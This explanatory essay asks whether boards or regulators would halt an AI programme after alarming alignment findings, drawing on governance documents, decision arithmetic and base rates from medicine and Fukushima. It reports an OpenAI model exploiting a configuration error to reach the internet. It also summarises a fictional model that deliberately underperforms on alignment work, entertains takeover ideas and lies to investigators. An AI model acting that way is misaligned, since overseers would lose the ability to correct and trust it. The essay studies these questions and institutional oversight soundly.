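# Would a governing body stop a development programme after alarming alignment findings? How institutions respond to bad safety news

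## What decision would the governing body face?

In an AI development programme, a company trains a succession of models, tests them, uses some in its own research and releases some to the public. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies run the largest programmes. Their researchers and some outside evaluators test models for signs of danger. These tests protect people only if someone with authority acts on the results, which may mean stopping work that the company has spent heavily on and that its competitors will probably continue. Whether the people in charge would stop depends on how institutions behave as well as on the models themselves, so the way boards, regulators and governments responded to past warnings about dangerous technologies is useful evidence.

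### Misalignment and the evidence for it

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend and would reject. This differs from misuse, such as when a model follows a criminal's instructions to write malicious code, and from ordinary error, such as getting a sum wrong. Developers describe how a model should behave in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, then train the model towards that description. But training can reward only what the developers can check. If an honest answer and one that merely looks honest score the same, training does not favour the honest one.

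*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a long fictional scenario about the next few years of AI, describes a classic form of the fault. The model follows its developers' document only as far as doing so serves some other goal, much as a chief executive might comply with regulations he would like to see repealed. Such a model behaves well for as long as good behaviour serves that goal, so the developers can learn little from its good record.

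An alignment finding is evidence about whether a system is misaligned. It can come from a test in which researchers stage a situation where the model could misbehave and apparently get away with it. It can also come from monitoring the model's daily work, or from inspecting its internals with probes, which are small classifiers trained to recognise patterns of internal activity associated with, for example, deception. Sometimes it comes from an incident, as in September 2026, when an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

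None of these directly shows what a model is trying to do. A capable model may recognise a staged test, probes raise false alarms, and an incident may have a more ordinary explanation than hostile intent. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, gave one such explanation in an interview for WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). Companies deliberately train their systems to be persistent, she said, and a persistent system may find an undesirable way round an obstacle. (That would still count as misalignment on the definition above, since the developers would reject the means, but it would not require hostile intent.) She added that there is no settled science yet for developing such systems safely. The people in charge are therefore likely to be given a disputed probability.

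### Who can stop a programme, and what counts as stopping

The governing body is whoever has formal power to stop the programme, which may be senior executives, a board, an oversight committee, a regulator or a government. Several of these often share that power. At OpenAI, a nonprofit controls the business, which is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission written into its charter. When OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, it signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) on who may decide what. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's.

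The memorandum explicitly covers halting a release but does not mention halting training. The committee's members could argue that a training run also falls under their authority, because the committee oversees safety practice in development as well as deployment and has an effective right of approval over the corporation's actions on safety. However, others would have strong reasons to disagree at that point.

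Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, secured similar terms. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the corporation's directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, and may not weigh stockholders' financial interests. The state's Attorney General represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are all of humanity, and receives advance notice of significant changes in governance, but this is a supervisory role without direct control over whether development stops.

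A governing body may also use its formal power and then see its decision reversed. OpenAI's nonprofit board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was soon back in the post. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* treats this episode as the start of OpenAI's restructuring.

A halt is any decision that stops work or release because of danger. It may be a pause, a withheld release or a cancellation. A partial pause stops some activities, such as one training run, while the rest of the programme continues. A moratorium is a halt that many parties in a field observe together, by agreement or by order. OpenAI used two of the milder kinds of halt in the autumn of 2026. It paused training of its most advanced models for eleven days, and Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that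 it held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. A prediction that a governing body "would stop" has to specify the kind of halt, because a body that readily pauses one training run for a fortnight may be quite unwilling to cancel a programme.

### The vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a work of fiction that five authors published in April 2025, contains the most concrete picture of the decision written for a wide public. It centres on an invented company, OpenBrain. Rodriguez and Cox say it has had millions of readers, including the US Vice President, JD Vance.

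By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a model that does AI research better than any human. An older model, Agent-3, helps monitor it. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they perform better on some alignment research. Noise should make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been deliberately underperforming and that the noise disrupted this. Probes also repeatedly indicate that Agent-4 is processing ideas about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during work that gives it no reason to. The company's researchers have also built deliberately misaligned models to test their methods, and found that they could not reliably detect the misalignment or train it away.

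The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and use it to build a more transparent system. Their opponents reply that probes and adversarial tests are both prone to false positives, and that the experiments with deliberately misaligned models show only that OpenBrain could fail to notice if Agent-4 were misaligned. They argue that even a misaligned Agent-4 could surely do little harm under constant monitoring in a secure data centre, and point out that DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is two months behind.

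A whistleblower then leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. Amid public anger, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, and both camps present their case to it. The chief executive, who feigns neutrality, proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while the company proceeds at almost full speed. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4. The quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the fault, and the story ends with human extinction.

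In the other ending the committee, under public pressure and afraid that the researchers may be right, votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Two members' votes differ between the endings. OpenBrain first cuts the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, then brings in outside experts, who question isolated copies about their past research and catch them in contradictory lies. The company shuts Agent-4 down only after it has this stronger evidence.

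The vote in the scenario is invented, so it is not evidence of how a real committee would vote. Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the ending in which the race continues, because it seemed to them the most plausible. They then wrote the slowdown ending to show how humans might stay in control from the same starting point. They do not recommend the slowdown ending and reject many of the choices in it, although they think slowing down was the better choice at the point where the two endings diverge. The scenario is useful here because it puts all the main arguments before one committee, which makes it possible to sort them with simple arithmetic.

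### The decision in symbols

Let *p* be the body's estimate of the probability that the system is dangerous. If the body continues and the system is dangerous, it suffers a loss *L*. If it stops, it suffers a loss *C* from delay, forgone benefits and lost advantage, whether or not the system is dangerous.

| | System is dangerous | System is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | *L* | 0 |
| Stop | *C* | *C* |

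The expected loss from continuing is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of danger and *L* is the loss from a catastrophe. The loss from stopping is *C*. A body that wants to minimise its expected loss stops when *p* exceeds *C*/*L*. If a catastrophe would be five times as bad as a halt, this threshold is one fifth, so the body stops once it thinks danger is more than 20% likely.

An alignment finding changes *p* according to Bayes's rule. The new odds of danger are the prior odds multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the system is misaligned than if it is not. (For simplicity, this treats "misaligned" and "dangerous" as the same thing.) If the body starts at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and the researchers bring evidence three times likelier under misalignment, the odds become 3 to 9 and the probability 25%. The body then stops if *C*/*L* is 0.2 but continues if it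 is 0.3, even though the evidence and its belief about the danger are the same in both cases. At 0.3, the evidence would have to be nearly four times likelier under misalignment for the body to stop.

A third body might agree that the threshold is 0.2 but begin with a prior of 5%. The same evidence raises its estimate to about 14%, which is below the threshold, so it also continues. An observer who saw only the votes could not tell that the second body continued because it thought the losses from stopping were too large, while the third doubted the danger. Stronger evidence might persuade either to stop. Reducing the losses from stopping would do more to persuade the second, and might not change the third's decision.

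The arguments in the Oversight Committee fit this scheme. The noise experiment and the probes raise *p*, and the possibility of false positives lowers it. The claim that a monitored Agent-4 could do little harm accepts the higher *p* but lowers *L*. DeepCent's two-month gap affects *C*, and a rival that would continue regardless further complicates the threshold. The rule that Delaware secured at OpenAI in effect excludes stockholders' money from *C*. Losing the lead probably still counts, since a director could sincerely believe that the mission would suffer if a less careful company got there first.

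*L* might be human extinction, which some people would say makes the sum hardly worth doing. If *L* is a thousand times *C*, the threshold is one in a thousand, and a body with a prior of 10% should have stopped before anyone brought it a finding. That arithmetic is right, but it makes stopping harder to predict. A body that is still running a programme, if it reasons this way at all, has already judged *p* to be below *C*/*L*. It thinks either that the danger is very unlikely or that stopping would sacrifice a great deal, and researchers who bring it bad news are arguing against that judgement.

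Real bodies also have more than two options, and a third, such as the chief executive's compromise, can change the decision. If *L* is 100, *C* is 20 and *p* is 25%, continuing has an expected loss of 25 and stopping has a loss of 20, so the body should stop. Now suppose the members can continue with extra training and monitoring, which add a loss of 2 and which they believe will remove half the danger. The expected loss falls to 14.5, so the compromise looks better than both alternatives. If the measures in fact remove none of the danger, the expected loss is 27, the worst of the three. A body that was ready to stop would then have continued because it wrongly believed the measures would work. In *AI 2027*, the measures also erased the signs that might have corrected that belief.

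A short pause can be worthwhile even when a full stop is not. Suppose *C*, the loss from stopping for good, is 30. The body would then rather continue, with an expected loss of 25. But if a pause with a loss of 5 would settle whether the system is dangerous, the body loses 5 for certain and another 30 only if the news is bad, which has a one-in-four chance. Its expected loss is then 12.5, so it may have good reason to pause, provided that the investigation can settle the question and nothing goes wrong in the meantime. The second condition is a big assumption if the system keeps running during the investigation.

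### Two ways to be wrong

A governing body can err by continuing a dangerous programme (a "wrong go") or by halting a safe one (a "wrong stop"). If its probabilities are sound, three in four of the programmes it halts at a 25% chance of danger will be safe, but halting them is still right if the threshold for stopping is 20%. One halted programme that turns out to have been harmless is therefore very weak evidence of whether the body judged well. A lower threshold leads to fewer wrong goes but more wrong stops, and only better evidence reduces both.

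This reasoning covers what a governing body should do given its own aims and estimates, which may differ from what it would do. Directors may never put a number on *p*, may never hear of the finding, or may count only the losses that fall on themselves. People who write about AI sometimes confuse what should happen with what would happen. In a note to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland say they are not presenting a recommendation as a prediction in the hope that it will come true. They judged the vote in that scenario the most plausible outcome, but thought it was the wrong decision. Someone who disagreed with them could just as consistently expect a halt and regret it. The AI Futures Project made its recommendation later and separately in *AI 2040*, where the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence by ten years.

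## How often do institutions stop when they are warned?

A forecaster predicting one committee's vote would normally start from a base rate, which here is the share of serious warnings about a technology that have led to a halt. Nobody seems to have calculated that share, and it cannot be estimated from famous disasters. People study a disaster because it happened, and investigators who then search a large organisation's files for warnings usually find some.

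We can learn little from disaster studies about how often institutions heed warnings, as an invented example shows. Suppose institutions receive 100 serious warnings about real dangers and halt in 90 cases. Ten disasters follow, and a historian who studies them all finds an ignored warning behind each. Now suppose the institutions halt in only 10 cases. Ninety disasters follow, and the historian again finds an ignored warning behind each. Institutions in the first scenario were nine times as likely to heed a true warning, but the disaster studies would look equally damning in both.

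The other 900 warnings were false, and most of them leave little trace, because when an institution ignores a false warning, nothing happens that anyone would write about. True warnings can also be hard to recognise afterwards. If an institution heeds one and prevents the disaster, sceptics can claim that the danger was never real.

The best-known collection of ignored warnings, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, is useful for learning how warnings fail, but a ratio of its late responses to quick ones would only reflect the editors' choices. The first volume (2001) covers 14 hazards, including radiation, whose first reported injuries date from 1896, and asbestos, which drew its first credible warning in 1898. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that in every case in that volume, warnings existed and nobody took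 preventive action. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. For the second volume (2013), the editors chose topics with an advisory board and commissioned authors who already knew the cases well. PreventionWeb counts five stories in it that show the benefits of a quick response.

### Clinical trials

To calculate a rate, researchers need a list of cases that someone drew up before knowing how they would end. Medicine has such lists because a clinical trial needs approval from a research ethics committee before it starts. Researchers can take every trial that a committee approved in a given year and find out what happened to each one.

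*Nonregistration, discontinuation, and nonpublication of randomized trials* (Speich, Gryaznov and colleagues, 2022) examined 326 randomised trials that ethics committees in Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada approved in 2012. Ninety-eight stopped early, but only six because of harm to patients. Thirty-six stopped because they could not recruit enough participants, and 16 stopped for futility, meaning the treatment looked unlikely to prove effective. For 27 the reason was unclear.

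Their study repeated one that Kasenda and colleagues published in 2014, on 1,017 trials approved between 2000 and 2003. The protocol for that earlier study, *Learning from failure*, predicted that 10–20% of trials would stop early, but about 25% did. *Premature Discontinuation of Prospective Clinical Studies Approved by a Research Ethics Committee* gives the reasons for stopping in two groups of randomised trials that together make up the same 1,017, and adds a set of non-randomised studies from Freiburg, Germany.

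| Studies | Number | Stopped early | Stopped for harm | Harm stops as a share of all studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials approved 2000–2003 | 1,017 | 253 | 24 | 2.4% |
| Randomised trials approved 2012 | 326 | 98 | 6 | 1.8% |
| Non-randomised studies, Freiburg | 241 | 32 | 3 | 1.2% |

So about one randomised trial in 50 stops because of harm. To work out how often trials stop when they are warned, we would also need the share of trials that produce a serious warning of harm, which the table doesn't give. If that share is 4%, half of the warned trials stop because of the warning, but if it is 20%, only one in ten does. The table shows only that at least about 2% of warned trials stop for this reason, which would be the rate if every trial produced a warning.

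Even the 2% is less certain than it looks. Speich and colleagues left out phase 1 trials, which often test a new drug in people for the first time and might produce more alarming results. The reason for stopping was also unclear in those 27 trials. If all of them had stopped because of harm, the share for 2012 would rise from 1.8% to about 10%. Speich and colleagues assumed that most stopped for reasons unrelated to their results, which is plausible but hard to check.

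This problem is worse in studies that rely on public trial registries. In *Rates of discontinuation and non-publication*, 36 of 57 discontinued fracture trials gave no reason on the registry, and none of the 36 investigators replied when the researchers wrote to ask. Safety was the reason for one of the other 21. In *Discontinuation and nonpublication analysis of chronic pain randomized controlled trials*, 53 of 112 discontinued trials gave no reason. The largest category among the reasons eventually found was "administrative recommendations", which combined changes of company strategy with advice from a trial's monitoring committee, so a halt for safety could easily go unnoticed in it.

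### Medicines already on sale

A medicine on the market is more like an AI model that a company has already released than a drug trial is, because its manufacturer earns money from it and patients rely on it. A trial usually involves a few hundred patients and has a planned end. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched regulators' websites, World Health Organization (WHO) lists, reference books and medical journals for products that left the market over suspected harm. They excluded herbal and over-the-counter products, and any that manufacturers dropped for purely commercial reasons. For each of the remaining 462, they looked for the first published report of the harm and the first withdrawal in any country.

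The median gap between the first report and a product's first withdrawal from a market was six years, and for a quarter of the products it was 15 years or more. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years. At least a quarter of these newer drugs left some market in the same calendar year as the first report, and another quarter took eight years or longer.

Some of this delay may be reasonable. A first report is often one doctor's account of one patient, and a regulator that acted on every such account would wrongly withdraw many drugs. But better evidence often never came. Case reports were the strongest evidence behind 71% of the withdrawals, while randomised trials or systematic reviews supported only 7%. Reliance on case reports has declined, to about a third of withdrawals among drugs launched since 2000, although there are only 26 such withdrawals.

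First reports of harm came sooner for newer drugs, but Onakpoya and colleagues found no matching fall in the time from report to withdrawal. If AI developers behave similarly, better tests for misalignment would produce earlier warnings but would not shorten the time developers take to act on them.

The review includes only withdrawn drugs, so it cannot show how many others drew similar reports and stayed on sale, perhaps with a new warning label or a restriction on who should take them. It also understates the delays for newer drugs. Because the list ends in 2013, a drug launched in 2005 could appear only if it was withdrawn within eight years, and any slower withdrawals are missing. Each delay is measured to the first withdrawal in any country, but patients elsewhere often waited longer or never saw the drug withdrawn.

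Only 43 of the 462 products left the market worldwide, and 179 left it in just one country. Some of the 179 may never have been on sale anywhere else. Even so, authorities with access to much the same medical literature often decided differently. The arithmetic in the previous section would lead us to expect this if they had different priors or different losses from stopping. A finding alone is therefore only limited evidence of what an institution will decide.

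### Alarms that critics called false

The sources so far concern halts after harm, or suspected harm, to patients. A forecaster also needs to know how often institutions stop unnecessarily. Hansen and Tickner tried to find out for environmental and health regulation, in work that began with the journal article *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). By searching the literature and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, they collected 88 cases that someone had described as over-regulation. Most came from a handful of books and articles by critics of precaution.

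They counted a case as a genuine false alarm if a regulator acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they set at 67%, that the risk did not exist. They consulted international scientific panels first, then national ones, then journals. The totals from their table of cases are as follows.

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
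| No regulator acted on the alarm | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have raised another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms, all American, were the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiating food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Only the irradiation case was a halt in the sense used here. In 1968 regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon because studies had linked an irradiated diet to ill effects in animals, including fewer surviving young. The Food and Drug Administration did not allow irradiated spices until 1983.

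The government was wrong to start the swine flu vaccination programme, but it stopped when reports of possible harm came in. After an outbreak among soldiers at one army base, it set out to vaccinate the whole population, and about 40 million people got the vaccine. The epidemic never came. By mid-December 1976 the authorities had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths, and the rate looked higher among vaccinated people. They suspended the programme less than nine months after President Ford had announced it.

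Hansen and Tickner conclude that regulators need not worry much about false alarms. Louis Anthony Cox disagreed, arguing in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that the reviewers had called risks "real" on weak grounds. For example, they had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. He argued that a reviewer using such criteria could label even a non-existent risk as real, and so would find few false alarms.

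Where the review was published makes it easier to suspect bias. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, a chapter in the same volume, blames "vested interests" for much of the opposition to precaution, and Hansen and Tickner suggest that industry may have promoted stories of over-regulation as a strategy. Some of their verdicts also look generous. They classify the stalled construction of American nuclear plants as a case where critics took too narrow a view of risk, partly because nuclear electricity was expensive. High cost is a good reason not to build a plant, but it has no bearing on whether the fear of accidents was sound.

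In reply, Hansen and Tickner concede that such judgements are partly subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They published their criteria and their verdict on every case, so anyone can redo the sorting. They think 88 cases are enough that the main finding would hold if some were reclassified.

Cox's objection somewhat weakens the result, but it does not establish that false alarms are common. Most cases removed from the "real" row would move to the uncertain row, since a false alarm requires good evidence of safety. The uncertain row is the bigger difficulty. If all 32 of those risks turned out not to exist, and regulators had acted on each, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36. Either way, the 88 cases are a sample of critics' complaints, so finding 4 false alarms among them is some evidence of how reliable those complaints were, but very little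 evidence of what share of all regulatory alarms are false.

### Technologies held back

Writers on AI have also listed technologies that people could have pursued but did not. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, describes dozens in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The United States abandoned nuclear-powered aircraft, and Edward Teller's planned ten-gigaton bomb, with about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, was never built. Maas later said his longlist had about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed much more analysis.

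*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, gives a shorter list of valuable technologies slowed by concern about safety or ethics. It includes human cloning, geoengineering, nuclear energy and early research on recombinant DNA. Another entry, vaccines against strep A, may have been a mistake to stop. By Grace's account, American regulators barred human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

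Both authors want to rebut the idea that people inevitably build whatever is useful, and a list of counterexamples is enough for that. But the list cannot show how often institutions stop when warned, because it includes only technologies that were held back. Grace acknowledges that she chose hers by guessing which technologies were valuable. Neither author started with all the technologies that drew serious warnings in, say, 1950 and followed them forward, as the trial researchers did with their approved protocols.

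Maas argues that such lists probably understate restraint, because people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties better than machines that were never built, and later observers tend to assume those machines would never have worked. This is a fair point about the missing cases, but many of the listed cases may not be examples of caution. Maas himself attributes some to cost, political infighting or diplomatic bargaining, and only a few to real concern about risk. He also attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, though weak batteries are an obvious alternative explanation.

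The nuclear energy case on Grace's list has a similar difficulty. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island is usually said to have stopped new construction in the United States, but it may have prolonged a halt that was already under way for financial reasons. Hansen and Tickner report that by September 1974 electricity companies had delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished plants by a year or more, and that 14 months later they had deferred 122. Borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

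A total is available for nuclear weapons programmes. Verfassungsblog counts roughly 31 to 38 that states began or considered, most of which they abandoned. That rate is far higher than in clinical trials, but it includes programmes abandoned for any reason, some of which had hardly begun. It is fairer to compare it with the 25–30% of trials that stop early for any reason.

### What the numbers support

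In the one field that keeps a proper list, around 2% of all programmes are halted because of danger. The chance that a board would stop after an alarming alignment finding must be at least that high, and is probably a good deal higher, because the 2% is a share of all trials, most of which never produce an alarming result. The figures above are consistent with estimates of that chance as far apart as 20% and 70%.

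The evidence on timing is better. When sales of a medicine are halted, the halt usually comes years after the first report, although a substantial minority come within a year. The swine flu vaccinations stopped within months. The authorities ran that programme themselves, were watching for side effects, and could suspend it without a manufacturer's agreement.

Halts are more common in some settings than in others, though often for reasons that have little to do with caution. Among 312 discontinued drug trials in China, *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* attributes 11.7% of the stopped cancer trials to safety, against 5.1% of the rest. Cancer drugs are often highly toxic, so these trials may produce more warnings. The same may be true of slimming drugs. An earlier review, cited in *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products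 because of adverse drug reactions*, found that most of them had left the market because of adverse reactions.

Differences between regulators are more informative, since their evidence overlaps. Excluding worldwide withdrawals, Onakpoya and colleagues counted 309 products withdrawn somewhere in Europe and 63 in Africa. The WHO assessed that 39% of African countries lacked adequate capacity to regulate medicines. The gap between the continents is the clearest sign in these data that the outcome depends on who receives a warning as well as on the warning itself. AI regulation is much younger than drug regulation, which is a reason to expect AI regulators to order fewer halts, or to order them more slowly.

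Some of the halts in these figures were also temporary. Of the 312 discontinued trials in China, 90 later restarted, and the most common reason these had stopped was a problem with the trial's design.

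## Does the warning reach the people who can act on it?

A governing body can weigh only the evidence it receives. The committee in *AI 2027* met only because someone had leaked the researchers' memo. In a real organisation, an employee who finds a problem may say nothing or soften the message, and a manager who hears about it may decide it needs more study before it goes higher. Some warnings do get through. In 1986, the engineers who feared for the space shuttle *Challenger* put their case to managers in a teleconference the night before launch.

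Most warnings can fail to reach the top even when everyone in the chain usually passes them on. If a warning has to go through four people, and each passes on 80% of the warnings they receive, only 41% reach the top (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This assumes that the four decide independently, which colleagues often don't.

### The mum effect

Psychologists call reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser demonstrated it in 1970 with 36 volunteers who thought they had come to compare deodorants. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, each volunteer overheard that a man called Glenn Lester should phone home at once, for either very good or very bad news. Someone playing Lester then walked in. Head, Griffin and Bateman (1984), in *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News*, report that 35 of the 36 told him there was a message. When the news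 was good, 82% also told him it was good, but when it was bad, only 26% told him it was bad, even after he asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

In a follow-up two years later, every volunteer gave good news to the person it concerned, but only half gave bad news. When an uninvolved third person came in instead, 85% told that person about the call and whether the news was good or bad. Bad news can therefore circulate among colleagues without reaching the person most affected, who in a company may be the manager whose programme is at risk.

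Researchers disagree about why people hold back bad news. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson found that volunteers delivering test results were slower to give bad ones only when they thought they were visible to the test-taker, which suggests that people are protecting their image. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, Dibble (2017) instead found that reluctance was most closely linked to fear of upsetting the other person. He asked 360 students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam mark. Among the 309 he analysed, average reluctance to share it was 5.44 out of 7 for a fail and 2.27 for a pass, and it made no difference whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email.

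An anonymous channel would help people who are protecting their image, but might do little for those who hate causing distress. The image explanation has better support, because Dibble measured only what students said they would feel. *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013) timed what 165 pairs of women did, and its results also fit the image explanation better.

People may be reluctant to pass on bad news even when it is important. In a field experiment, *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if someone had lost them. Except in Madrid, finders were more likely to send on cards with good news than cards with bad news, but only when the message was important.

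A clear duty to report may help more. In Head and colleagues' own experiment, 35 students played middle managers whose job included passing on budget decisions. They delivered refusals face to face more often than by phone or memo, although the researchers had expected them to choose less personal methods. But the managers were giving bad news to subordinates, who had no power over them.

### Reporting a failing project

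Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, studied people's willingness to report bad news to their superiors. They asked 192 undergraduates to imagine that they had found major defects in software their company had promised to a customer, and to say how willing they were to tell the boss immediately. In some versions an outside supplier had written the faulty part and would take the blame, while in others the student was responsible for it. Delivery was due in either one month or twelve.

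Students were more willing to report when the supplier was at fault. A near deadline also made them more willing, but only indirectly, by strengthening their sense that the boss ought to know and that they were responsible for saying so. Both effects were modest. *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (Park, 2007), the dissertation that contains the study, gives the strength of each link in the statistical model. Multiplying the links along each path and adding up the paths gives a shift in willingness of about 0.26 standard deviations for a one-standard-deviation change in perceived fault, and about 0.12 for the same change in perceived urgency.

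Neither condition is likely to help a researcher who finds signs of misalignment. The researcher's own company, perhaps their own team, usually built the model, so there is no supplier to blame. The danger may also lie in a later model, with no known date for when it would arise.

The direction of these effects probably carries over to working engineers, but the size may not. The students averaged 1.7 years' experience on software teams. But they were filling in a questionnaire, with no real boss or job to worry about, and their average willingness to report at once was fairly high, at 5.3 out of 7. They could only choose whether to report, while a real engineer can also work late and try to fix the problem quietly. The defects in the scenario were also certain, while an engineer with a disputed alignment finding has a respectable reason to wait.

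In a 1986 survey summarised by The Decision Lab, Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani asked more than 300 employees of a large public utility how often they withheld, filtered or altered information meant for their superiors. Those who trusted their supervisors reported doing so less, and those who were unsure of their own role reported doing so more.

Softening a warning is harder to detect than withholding it, because the boss still receives a report. According to The Decision Lab, when the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the *Challenger* accident, engineers put the chance of an engine failure at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300, while the head of NASA put it at 1 in 100,000. The Decision Lab suggests that people at each level lowered the risk estimate before passing it on. That may be right, but the gap would look the same if managers had heard the engineers' figure and not believed it.

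### Why employees keep quiet

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four of them (85%) remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought was important. Many gave several reasons for staying silent.

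| Reason for staying silent | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Own inexperience or junior position | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| A hierarchical or unreceptive organisation | 30% |
| Damage to working relationships | 27.5% |
| Speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion | 22.5% |
| Harm or embarrassment to someone else | 20% |
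| An unsupportive supervisor | 20% |

The 85% is the share of interviewees who had withheld at least one concern, not the share of concerns that go unreported. It also may not apply more widely, because the interviewees were part-time business students at one university who had volunteered for a study about speaking up at work. Their reasons for keeping quiet are more useful than the total. So is the finding that 26 of the 34 who had kept quiet believed colleagues knew about the same problem and were also saying nothing. A problem can be common knowledge in a department without anyone having told its head. One man at a non-profit said that staff who saw holes in the research process generally didn't mention them to the project directors.

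Later work by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan supports the first row of the table. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes their laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers. People who felt powerless were more likely to stay silent. According to IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?*, this effect was weaker among those who thought their supervisor was open to input.

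### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima Daiichi

A warning can also stall after employees have done everything expected of them. In 2008 a subsidiary of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) estimated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could strike the company's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. TEPCO later explained that it had prepared the plant for tsunamis of 5.4 to 6.1 metres, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers.

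The higher figure came from a different assumption about earthquakes. In July 2002 the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along a stretch of ocean trench that runs past Fukushima. Power Magazine reports that government experts estimated a 20% chance of an earthquake of at least magnitude 8 in the area over 30 years. The regulator's guidelines had explicitly covered tsunamis since 2006, and operators were rechecking their plants, but TEPCO had left tsunamis for its final report.

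TEPCO's staff took the result to Sakae Muto, deputy head of the nuclear division, in June 2008. In July he decided to ask the engineering society to examine the estimate and did not order any new defences, because he judged that it was too early to act. The warning had reached a senior executive promptly, so the mum effect did not stop it.

The warning then moved very slowly. *tepco knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011), a press report based on the company's account, states that Ichiro Takekuro, the executive vice president in charge of nuclear plants, had heard the result by June 2010, but that the board did not discuss it. TEPCO gave the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent waves of more than 15 metres into the plant. The reactors lost their cooling, and more than 110,000 people had to leave their homes, according to the *Executive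 Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) by the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations.

Muto's decision was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. The estimate was a trial calculation that gave a height more than twice that from the established method, and he referred it to the society responsible for that method. The delay also seemed fairly safe. If the chance of a major earthquake was 20% over 30 years and the same every year, it was about 2% over the 32 months between his decision and the disaster, and not every such earthquake would have flooded the plant. But he could have started on cheap precautions while he waited for the society.

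### What the courts decided

Japanese courts have disagreed about whether this warning required action. In October 2017, a court ruled that the state and TEPCO could have prevented the disaster. It found that the industry ministry should have ordered the company to move its emergency generators to higher ground and make the reactor buildings watertight (Claims Journal, 2017). The Supreme Court rejected the state's liability in 2022, and the Tokyo High Court did the same in December 2023. The High Court reasoned that the tsunami's size and direction were so far outside the estimates that stricter regulation would not have been enough (JURIST, 2023). This is a serious point in TEPCO's defence, but a warning can deserve action even if the action later proves inadequate.

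The cases against the executives dealt more directly with how reliable the warning was. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion in a shareholder suit. The court held that the 2002 assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability" (quoted in The Asahi Shimbun, *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction*, 2022). It also held that Muto's referral amounted to a failure to act.

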